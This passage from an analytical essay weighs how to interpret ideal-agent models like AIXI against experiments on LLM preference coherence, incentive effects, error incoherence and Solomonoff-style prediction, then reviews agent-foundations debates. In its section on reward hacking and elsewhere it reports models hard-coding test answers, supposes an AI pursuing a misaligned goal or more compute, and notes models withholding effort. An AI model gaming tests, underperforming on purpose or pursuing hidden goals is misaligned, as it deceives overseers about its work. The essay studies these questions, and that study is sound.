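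The researchers had each model compare each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, showing how often it chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A coherent chooser's curve should never fall. On average across 16 configurations, 59.5% of the curves passed this test. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Some of their choices therefore formed cycles, in which they chose A over B, improved A over A, and B over improved A.

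The share of curves that passed varied with size and with whether the model reasoned before answering:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model is less coherent than the middle one in both columns. Reasoning improved scores greatly in that family and slightly in two other models, but GLM-4.5's score fell.

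A curve fails this test if it dips even slightly at any step. The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text, yet 87.4% of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend. Even the weaker scores are far from random, since seven different win rates in a random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times. Flat curves pass, including those from a model that never chooses the ladder's outcome. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its curves showed a reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. The ranking of models therefore partly reflects how decisive they are. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, though this may not have helped it much, since nearly every model agreed about their order.

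Under the descriptive reading, these well-measured reversals refute the claim that one fixed utility function describes all of these choices. A utility function may still be a useful approximation, because the outcome's position on the ladder helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

The implications for the limiting-case reading are less clear. Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence rises with scale, but they point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes size a poor measure of how capable a model is. Someone who still thinks capable systems approach a utility maximizer has to specify whether "capable" means having more parameters, more training or more time to think. In the GPT-5.4 family, time to think helped more than size did.

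Coherence also depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for outcomes about life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the systems reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. This is a problem for a minimal model of choice that leaves out training data but is meant to explain how a system chooses on contested subjects.

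### Whether preferences motivate anything

An expected-utility maximizer acts on its preferences, but a system could report consistent preferences without otherwise acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for the outcomes they choose in surveys. They first repeated the utility measurements on seven models, and the fitted utility functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

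They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would pay for some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which version had produced each.

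Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The models were not writing their best essays, even when a highly ranked outcome was at stake. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and added a plea for effort, the entries written after the plea won 76.8% of the time. This counts against the argument that we should expect a tie because a real maximizer would write its best essay for any worthwhile prize. A defender could still say that the models regarded the competition as fictional, or that they also prefer to exert less effort.

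When the prize was something harmful that developers had probably trained models to avoid, entries written for it won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no stated prize. So training can make some considerations affect the quality of a model's work, but the survey utilities don't appear to affect it, at least on these tasks.

This result refutes the descriptive claim that the measured utilities are what the model is working towards, which readers of *Utility Engineering* could easily assume. It fits the multiple-models reading rather well, because the same utility function is accurate for survey answers but useless for predicting essay quality. It doesn't bear much on the limiting-case reading, since Zhou and Ackerman did not measure how the result changes with capability. A similar experiment on increasingly capable models would be informative.

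### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Forecasts based on ideal agents usually involve a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of actual models look like that. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

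Researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent mistakes on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

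Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the effect of length. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The scores were similar, but the errors were considerably more incoherent in the attempts that happened to run long. However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

They conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. This conclusion is stronger than the measure supports, because incoherence can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3. Its total error falls from 16 to 4, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

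Something similar happened in their most controlled experiment. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so on this measure they were more incoherent. Someone who holds the limiting-case reading can accept this result entirely, because the networks still came closer to an ideal optimizer as they grew.

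A related problem with programming tasks is that a model's incoherence on a given test rises with its pass rate. If its code passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error is $1-p$ and incoherence equals $p$. A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to 60% triples its incoherence on that test, whatever its goals. The comparison of long and short attempts is more convincing because the two groups had similar scores, and incoherence can differ even at the same average pass rate. For example, with an average pass rate of one half across two tests, a model that always passes one and always fails the other has an incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

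A model can also make consistent mistakes without having a goal that causes them. If it always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry, it may have learned something false. Conversely, an agent with a fixed goal of getting more computing power might try a different server on each attempt, so its results would look scattered.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for their forecast. The systems that optimize one fixed quantity form a set of measure zero among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. But developers don't pick systems at random, and a forecaster needs a system only to come close to optimizing. The set of systems that come close can be much larger than the set that optimize perfectly.

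The experiments count against the descriptive reading on the tasks they cover, because steady pursuit of a single wrong goal poorly describes many of these errors. They don't show how often systems pursue a wrong goal steadily on other tasks, and a few failures like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could do more damage than thousands of scattered mistakes. The models tested also date from 2025, and later systems complete much longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues also show that incoherence depends on error correction. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. A system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, but it may be able to check its work before it acts.

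### Predicting as Solomonoff's method would

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Some researchers think language models do something similar during in-context learning, when they pick up a pattern from their prompt without any change to their parameters. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting and that a trained model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position.

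Wyeth, who extended AIXI with Hutter, tested how well language models predict sequences from Solomonoff's distribution without being trained to do so (*LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*). The models did reasonably well, and larger ones seemed slightly better on long sequences. When a critic on a forum asked for a testable prediction from this kind of theory, Wyeth said he had predicted this result.

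Wyeth describes the experiment as a one-week project with a slightly rushed analysis, and says it remains unclear whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work fairly well. He has called the link to Solomonoff induction very loose. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because many random programs produce simple output. If a program prints 010101 and so on, Solomonoff's method will soon predict the next digit, but so will a method that just counts which digit usually follows which.

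Telling these methods apart requires sequences that a short program could generate but that counting alone can't predict. Peter Bloem's experiments include some. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of universal Turing machines. Bloem built on this work in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), but he instead fed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, and fed some of the output through further random networks. The resulting text is meaningless but partly predictable. He trained larger networks on about 20 million sequences of it, each 512 characters long, and then tested them on real data they had not been trained on.

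The trained networks predicted English Wikipedia, a German book and computer code far better than chance. They also beat a counting method that uses up to five previous characters on this real data, and larger networks did better. When trained further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, they learned faster than a network that started from scratch, by about a million examples, though both ended up at a similar level.

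On most of the artificial sequences, however, the networks did no better than counting. In one such sequence, each block of twelve bits consists of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, so a perfect predictor needs an average of half a bit per character. A very short program captures this rule, and Solomonoff's method would learn it quickly, but Bloem's networks didn't solve it. He concedes that a truly universal model should have no trouble with such tasks, and that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

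That failure clearly conflicts with describing these networks as Solomonoff predictors. The improvement with size gives the limiting-case reading some support, but it shows only that larger networks predict real text better, which they might do by approaching some other method. Bloem designed the training data to resemble Solomonoff's distribution, so his results, like those of MC-AIXI-CTW, provide little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

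Bloem also proved a bound on how much his procedure can lose. If a predictor mixes many hypotheses and gives the true one a weight of 1/1024, it loses at most 10 bits compared with someone who knew the truth, however long the data. Repeated random computation has a similar guarantee relative to a universal machine that runs for $n$ steps, but the bound grows with every step. If each step adds 10 bits, the bound for 1,000 steps is 10,000 bits. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for any fixed number of steps, but not for a machine that may run forever, which is the kind Solomonoff's definition uses.

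### Cheating for a better score

AIXI maximizes reward, so reward hacking is a natural place to look for evidence. According to Turner, most known cases resemble hard-coding the answers to tests, and few involve tampering with the score itself.

Hard-coded answers show that training on a flawed score can produce behaviour that fits the score better than the developers' wishes, but not that the model has reward as its goal. To test that, researchers would have to make the model choose between finishing the task and getting the score. A model that chose the score across many tasks would resemble AIXI in the respect relevant to seizing the reward signal.

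Even for someone who reads AIXI as a limit, a rise in cheating with capability would be hard to interpret. Suppose a weak model finds a loophole in 10% of its tasks and a strong one in 50%, and each exploits half the loopholes it finds. The strong model cheats on 25% of its tasks and the weak one on 5%, but they are equally likely to exploit a loophole once they find it. Researchers would have to point out the same loopholes to both models before comparing them. To test the minimal-model reading, they would also have to vary the training, since a model that had never been rewarded for passing tests might not exploit the loopholes.

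The experiments on scattered errors can't detect this kind of cheating. Hägele and colleagues counted a programming task as solved if the code passed the tests, so a program with the answers written into it would have counted as a success. They believe flawed scoring played no meaningful part in their tasks, but they worry about cases where it would. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. A more capable model may close only the first gap.

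Suppose the two gaps are 2 and 1 and the variance is 9, so squared bias is $(2+1)^2=9$ and incoherence is 0.5. If greater capability reduces the first gap to 0.1 and the variance to 0.1 but leaves the second gap at 1, squared bias is $1.1^2=1.21$ and incoherence falls below 0.08. Nearly all of the remaining error would then be consistent pursuit of the flawed objective. So the researchers who expect accidents from advanced systems also describe how such systems could become more like the ideal agent that pessimists fear.

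### What could count against a solution in principle

None of these results could refute the reading of AIXI as a solution in principle, because that reading makes no claim about trained systems. The relevant objections are mathematical and philosophical, such as the theorem about dogmatic priors, which shows that AIXI can stay in its room forever even with unlimited computing power.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents Solomonoff's method as an attempt to meet two plausible demands on a universal predictor, both about computability, and argues that it fails. His proof generalizes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of a sequence of bits, we can build a sequence in which the next bit is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor,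 so the sequence is computable too, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a better than even chance. A universal predictor therefore can't be computable, and Solomonoff's is not computable. Sterkenburg also questions whether the method is a useful ideal for people who develop machine-learning methods.

Soares predicted that studying solutions in principle would produce useful tools, and experiments can partly test whether it has. Bloem's training method is a modest success, because he used the theory to decide where to look for useful training data. Wan and Mei also derived a practical rule from their theory, which is to fill a prompt with examples the model is less confident about. They report that this worked significantly better than using examples the model was confident about, especially for smaller models. But a teacher who knew nothing of Solomonoff's work might also give a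 student the problems he finds difficult, so the rule's success is weak evidence for the theory.

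## How far mismatched readings explain the disagreement

Two people who read an ideal-agent model differently without saying so could argue for years about whether such models are useful, each convinced that the other was ignoring the obvious. Most of the debate may seem to be a misunderstanding of this kind.

We can test that diagnosis against written debates. If it is right, opponents should appeal to different kinds of evidence, and they should disagree less once they say what they think the model is for. People who read the model the same way should also disagree less than people who read it differently.

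### Whether a theory of agency needs experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tried to explain why outsiders often find his field baffling. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is. Altair spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and he wrote that it's "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to this work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks it would be far too dangerous to create one to study. He also thinks existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He compared his work to the theory of computation, where a good definition let mathematicians prove a great deal about computers without building any. He thinks he has already gathered enough observations of agents in decades of ordinary life.

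The most popular reply came from an anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety. The critic argued that for every simple model that accurately describes a complicated system, there are countless similar-looking ones that don't, and only observation can tell them apart. People remember the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The critic suggested testing theories of agency on humans and on current AI models, which are cheap to query, and saw little reason to expect a theory that applies to neither to apply to the first powerful AI. Soares himself has written that the first such minds will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess".

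Mismatched readings explain well why Altair relies on theorems and on precedents from computer science, while the critic wants predictions about people and chatbots. But they also argued over the history of science, which both accepted as evidence. Another reader, aysja, listed ideas that came from thinking rather than experiment, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic answered that such theories lasted because scientists then checked them and threw out the ones that failed.

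The critic seems to have the stronger case on this point. Altair noted that nuclear physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first try, but the first reactor came after four years of measurements on fission, some on smaller piles of uranium that couldn't sustain a reaction. Experiments on weak agents would be the obvious counterpart to those measurements. Altair also said that Turing developed his theory so that people could build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics and that his theory just happened to be convenient for others later. That makes the theory of computation look more like one of the lucky cases the critic had warned about.

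Altair's replies narrowed the dispute a little. He explained that he hadn't used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic. He intended to apply his theory once he had one, but after a little over three years of work he didn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. He also said his whole purpose was to reduce the risk from AI. The critic believed him but still didn't see how the research would do that.

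Mateusz Bagiński, another reader, changed his view more. He had doubted that anyone could understand agency without new observations, but the comparison with computation persuaded him that it might be possible. He still thought agency might turn out to be more like complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to discover others by observation or simulation. He mentioned Kleiber's law, by which an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses about 8 times as much energy. Biologists noticed this pattern before they explained it by the networks that carry supplies around an animal's body. People who agree completely on what a theory of agency is for can still disagree about whether agency resembles computation or metabolism, because that is a question about agency itself.

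A separate exchange under the same essay looks more like a pure misunderstanding. Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory because, he argued, both fields study things nobody can test, which in agent foundations are "idealized superintelligent systems". Altair called this a straightforward misconception. He wanted a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell replied that he had been describing the field's method, not its goal. Altair said that description was also wrong, both for his own work and for most of the work of Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo, John Wentworth and Turner.

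Once the misunderstanding was cleared up, Showell asked to see the predictions. Wyeth pointed to his experiment with language models and Solomonoff's distribution, but Altair had no predictions to offer yet. Showell doubted that the field's models were relevant because it had long failed to connect them with real systems. Someone who fully shared Altair's aims could have the same doubt.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair says that experiments on existing models wouldn't help him, and in the comments he hopes to predict how such models behave. These statements can both hold. A theory of boiling makes the testable prediction that water at 60 °C stays liquid, although nobody would develop the theory by watching water at that temperature. But almost any theory of boiling would pass that test. If current models really don't display the phenomenon Altair is studying, then predicting their behavior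 correctly will be weak evidence that his theory is right about powerful agents.

### What reviewers thought MIRI was doing

An exchange from 2016 is a better test, because one side answered the other point by point. Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding whether to fund MIRI, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent papers by MIRI's researchers. One paper was about a theorem-proving program that reasons about its own proofs, and two others were about assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, responded to 24 extracts from the reviews.

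Two reviewers assumed that MIRI expected powerful AI systems to reason much as theorem provers do. One objected that real agents would use logic when useful but mostly rely on rules of thumb. Soares replied that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that the systems he had in mind needed to resemble theorem provers only as much as humans do. He used logic because mathematicians already have good tools for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7".

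Another reviewer proposed an easier way round the main obstacle in the first paper. A consistent logical system of the relevant kind can't prove its own reliability, but its designers can add an axiom stating that the original system is reliable, then another stating that the extended system is reliable, and so on. An agent that starts with a million such axioms can trust a successor with one fewer, and that successor can trust the next, for a million generations. Soares replied that nobody planned to run such agents, though the proposal would be a good answer if someone did. He wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning break down when they refer to themselves, which the proposal didn't explain.

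The mismatch is especially clear in a disagreement about speed, in which a reviewer and Soares agreed about the mathematics but drew opposite conclusions from it. The reviewer complained that algorithms which enumerate all proofs take exponential time and would quickly become unusable. An algorithm that needs $2^{2^n}$ steps, for instance, already needs about $10^{308}$ when $n$ is 10. To Soares, "doubly exponential" mainly meant computable, which he counted as progress because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning were not computable.

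Stating the purpose of the work settled some of these points but left a dispute about priorities. A reviewer preferred research like the improvement of Q-learning. This standard method for training agents tends to overestimate how well things will go. Suppose two actions are both really worth 0, and each estimate is independently as likely to be 1 too high as 1 too low. An agent that trusts the higher estimate will expect 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average back to 0. Soares agreed that such research was good, but he expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI would add more by working on problems they were unlikely to take up.

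Soares expected two differences to explain most of the gap between MIRI's priorities and those of Open Philanthropy's advisers, neither of which concerns how to read a formal model. First, he and the reviewers agreed that, by default, people probably won't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding. Second, he thought it easier than they did for basic research to influence which kind of powerful AI comes first.

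By a rough count, six of the 24 extracts show a reviewer and Soares reading the work differently. Many of the rest are about ordinary matters, such as a gap in a proof or neglected literature, and both sides judged these by the same standards. For example, one reviewer found several problems in the proof of a main result. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague published clarifications.

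### Building an agent or predicting one

In 2020 Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, had a long exchange with Rohin Shah that began in the comments on Ngo's essay on realism about rationality. Shah suspected that MIRI's research made sense only if rationality had a theory about as exact as those of physics. Demski replied that he had different reasons for doing it. He was confused about agency, and he thought work on AI safety was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. He did not think there was one true rationality out in the world.

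Demski suggested that critics were confusing a theory that might let people build an agent from the ground up with one that might let them predict roughly what any rational agent will do. He could see how someone might mistake a claim about the first for the much stronger claim about the second. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* draws a similar line between a theory for designing artificial agents and one for describing agents that already exist, such as people.

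Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, put the distinction in logical notation. Let $P(x)$ mean that we can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system $x$ will act. People who want to build an agent need a theory that makes $\exists x\,P(x)$ true, which means that $P$ holds for at least one advanced system. People who want to predict agents need $P$ to hold for all advanced systems, or $\forall x\,P(x)$, including trained systems whose workings nobody understands.

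The forum commenter mattmacdermott objected that predicting and building are different tasks, because writing a perfect chess program is not the same as summarizing how an arbitrary program plays. The notation obscures this difference by making predicting look like a harder version of building. A game in which players take one or two stones from a pile illustrates the difference. A perfect player leaves a multiple of three whenever possible. Suppose a program always removes one stone instead. The theory of perfect play predicts its move correctly when the pile is one more than a multiple of three, predicts it incorrectly when the pile is two more, and makes no prediction when the pile is a multiple of three. The description "it always takes one" predicts every move correctly but is useless as a strategy for winning.

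Once they had separated the two aims, Shah restated his doubt. He argued that engineers can build complicated things on a theory only if its predictions are extremely precise, because they stack many layers of design on top of it. If each layer is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, ten layers are all correct about 90% of the time, and a hundred layers only about 37%. A programmer adding two numbers in Python can ignore this because the answer is basically always correct. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would ever be precise enough to support such a structure, and that Demski would guess otherwise.

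Demski suggested a different way to reach high confidence, based on computer security. Experts in that field look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely, and don't need an exact model of every attacker. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, which a theory of rationality doesn't describe directly.

They agreed more about whether such a theory would arrive in time to affect real AI systems, and both were pessimistic. Demski was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without the theory, so he worked on the assumption that it would arrive. Their careful sorting of aims did help, because it replaced a vague argument about whether rationality is "real" with disagreements about how precise a theory can be and how bad the alternatives are.

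### Several arguments for the same research

Before the paper with Manheim, Issa Rice surveyed the debate in a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), and complained that "it's not even clear what the disagreement is about". HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for much of its theoretical research. Rice and Manheim then distinguished four arguments for this research. They didn't classify the arguments by how they read ideal-agent models, but each fits one of the readings fairly naturally.

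| Argument | Claim | Nearest reading | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research helps with some safety problems, whether or not it is the most important kind. | One of several incompatible models | It might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. |
| Deconfusion | Nobody can make advanced AI safe while people are so confused about agency, and the research makes them less so. | Solution in principle | An imprecise theory may be too far removed from real systems to help. |
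| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build an agent they understand from the ground up. | Solution in principle, used as a blueprint | No such theory may exist, or it may cost too much to use in practice. |
| Prediction | An exact theory would let people predict roughly how any agent will act. | Approximate description | Reasoning may be too messy for a theory that covers every agent. |

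The blueprint reading fits awkwardly with the others. A builder corrects a house that doesn't match its blueprint, rather than correcting the blueprint as we would an inaccurate map. Someone who wants an exact theory in order to build an agent from it therefore needn't worry that today's language models don't fit the theory, but does have to worry that other people will build a powerful system first by other means.

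Rice and Manheim found that proponents had sometimes used more than one of these arguments and sometimes left it unclear which they were making. This supports the diagnosis and partly excuses the critics. Ngo admitted in a comment on riceissa's post that he had, on a couple of occasions, criticized something that wasn't crucial to the people doing the work. He added that when nobody has laid out a position clearly, a critic has to clarify it before rebutting it.

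Critics also contributed to the confusion. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to think MIRI relied on it. They cite, for example, Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, who objected that AIXI and Solomonoff induction didn't seem to have applied to real AI systems. One can read his objection as a reply to either of the last two arguments in the table. It has much less force against someone who hopes only to become less confused.

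Wentworth, who doesn't speak for MIRI, accepted the prediction argument when he saw it written down. He said this was mainly what he was working towards and called the argument "both sufficient and true". By "prediction" he means something like what physicists do when they calculate a gas's behaviour without following each molecule. The laws that govern the molecules determine that behaviour in principle, but in practice nobody could calculate it molecule by molecule.

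Manheim argued in the comments that a theory is precise when people can tell how far wrong it is, a point that applies to approximate descriptions in general. Economists know that people aren't perfectly rational, but they keep the rational agent partly because they can begin to estimate the resulting error. That is harder with more realistic psychology, which they can't build into a model of a whole market. If Manheim is right, a critic who shows that an ideal agent is unrealistic and a defender who replies that all models are wrong have each done only half the job, because neither has estimated the error.

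Researchers who agree on how to read ideal-agent models can still disagree widely about whether this research should be the top priority. According to Rice and Manheim, those who want to make it the top priority must hold both that work on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed and that at least one of the deconfusion, precise specification and prediction arguments is sound. Suppose two researchers both put the chance that at least one of those arguments is sound at 40%, but one gives safety work on machine learning a 90% chance of success and the other gives it 20%. If the two questions are independent, the first gives the whole case a 4% chance of being right and the second gives it 32%, an eightfold difference that comes entirely from their views on machine learning safety.

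### Changing readings in the middle of an argument

A less charitable diagnosis is that defenders of ideal-agent models switch readings whenever it suits them. They treat the model as a forecast when they argue that AI is dangerous, then say it was only ever a source of concepts when somebody points out that real systems behave differently. Rice and Manheim don't make this accusation, and showing that people were ambiguous doesn't show that they were evasive. But the accusation would be serious if it were true, because a forecast that its defenders withdraw whenever it is tested gives no reason for alarm.

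Soares provides some material for it. He told the reviewers that real systems needn't resemble theorem provers, yet he also argued that if rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work too well either. That second remark is about real systems, and there are exceptions to it. Mathematicians can approximate a certain integral with the series

$$1-0.1+0.02-0.006+0.0024-\cdots,$$

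whose terms are $n!/10^n$ with alternating signs. The full series has no sum, because its terms eventually grow without limit. Yet the five terms shown add up to 0.9164, which is within 0.1% of the integral. A method that fails when someone carries it out in full can thus work very well when they stop early.

The example also supports Soares's next point, that designers need to know what distinguishes reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. Mathematicians can trust the five terms because they have a theory of when to stop. In his comments, Soares moved between a claim about what researchers need to understand and a claim about what real systems will do, but he gave a reason for each.

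Soares did the same when a reviewer guessed that MIRI expected self-modifying agents to turn themselves into ideal reasoners. He found this fairly plausible but said it wasn't high on his list of concerns. He was more worried that any sufficiently advanced system will have reasons to correct its own irrationalities, so he thought designers shouldn't rely on an irrationality to keep it safe. This is a claim about what happens as systems improve. One may find the argument for it weak, but he stated it openly and cited a separate paper in support.

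Altair says there are extremely good reasons to expect powerful agents that are dangerous by default, but these reasons can't come from his theorems, which he hasn't proved yet. His forecast rests on other arguments. Its credibility depends on those arguments, and the mathematical character of his research doesn't count in its favour.

The general defence is that one model can serve several purposes, provided its user argues for each. An economist may use the model of a perfectly competitive market both to define efficiency and to predict the price of wheat. She needs evidence about the wheat market for the prediction but not for the definition. If the actual price is quite different from the one she predicted, she can keep the definition but must revise or abandon the prediction.

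That suggests a fair test of whether someone is being evasive when they answer a failed prediction by saying that the model only clarifies concepts. The accusation is justified if they go on citing the same theorem as a reason to expect disaster, but not if they become less confident in their forecast or show that it rests on something else. The exchanges with Altair and Soares contain no clear case of such evasion, but they are a small sample, and both men were explaining their research to sceptics, when people tend to be careful.

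### When people share a reading

If mismatched readings were the main source of disagreement, people who share a reading should mostly agree. But in the dispute about embeddedness, Wyeth and his opponents all treat AIXI as an ideal and still disagree about whether the Cartesian boundary is a minor or a fundamental defect.

Different readings of "ideal", as a limit, a bound or a standard, may well explain some of the dispute, but not all of it. Even if everyone agreed to talk only about the limit, they would still disagree about whether an agent that treats its own actions as coming from outside the world would learn enough from small injuries to avoid a fatal one. That question is about a precisely defined kind of agent, and a proof or a simulation might answer it.

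The comments on riceissa's post contain another case. Wentworth thought a theory for predicting arbitrary agents was achievable. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that anyone could have one during the critical period when very capable AI is new. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research is also mathematical, thought it too ambitious because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable. All three were responding to the same definition and had some sympathy for this style of research, so their disagreement was about feasibility.

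People who read a theory differently can also do the same work. Demski doubts that there is a true rationality to discover. Yudkowsky once wrote that building general AI would require enough mastery of rationality to make a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Yet both worked on the foundations of agency at MIRI. Rice and Manheim report that most people in these discussions, whatever their view of HRAD, see value in pursuing several approaches to AI safety at once.

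Mismatched readings explain how these arguments go wrong better than they explain why people hold opposing views. They account for the many replies that begin by disowning the position under attack, and for the reviewer who saw a useless algorithm where Soares saw progress. People who share a reading still disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe without understanding how it reasons, whether agency has a compact theory, whether anyone can find that theory in time, and how long researchers can work without experimental feedback before they go astray. Any one of these differences can lead two people to fund different research.

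It is still worth matching readings first, because the remaining questions are ones that evidence could help to answer. A few questions would usually reveal a mismatch early on:

- Is the claim about a system we can name, about whatever systems people build next, or about any possible agent?
- If no existing system behaved like the model, would you withdraw the claim, or say that it was never about existing systems?
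- Do you want the theory so that you can build an agent, or so that you can predict one that somebody else has trained?
- If real systems are supposed to approach the model, what has to increase, and how would we measure the remaining gap?
- Which of your forecasts would you still make if the theorem turned out to be false?
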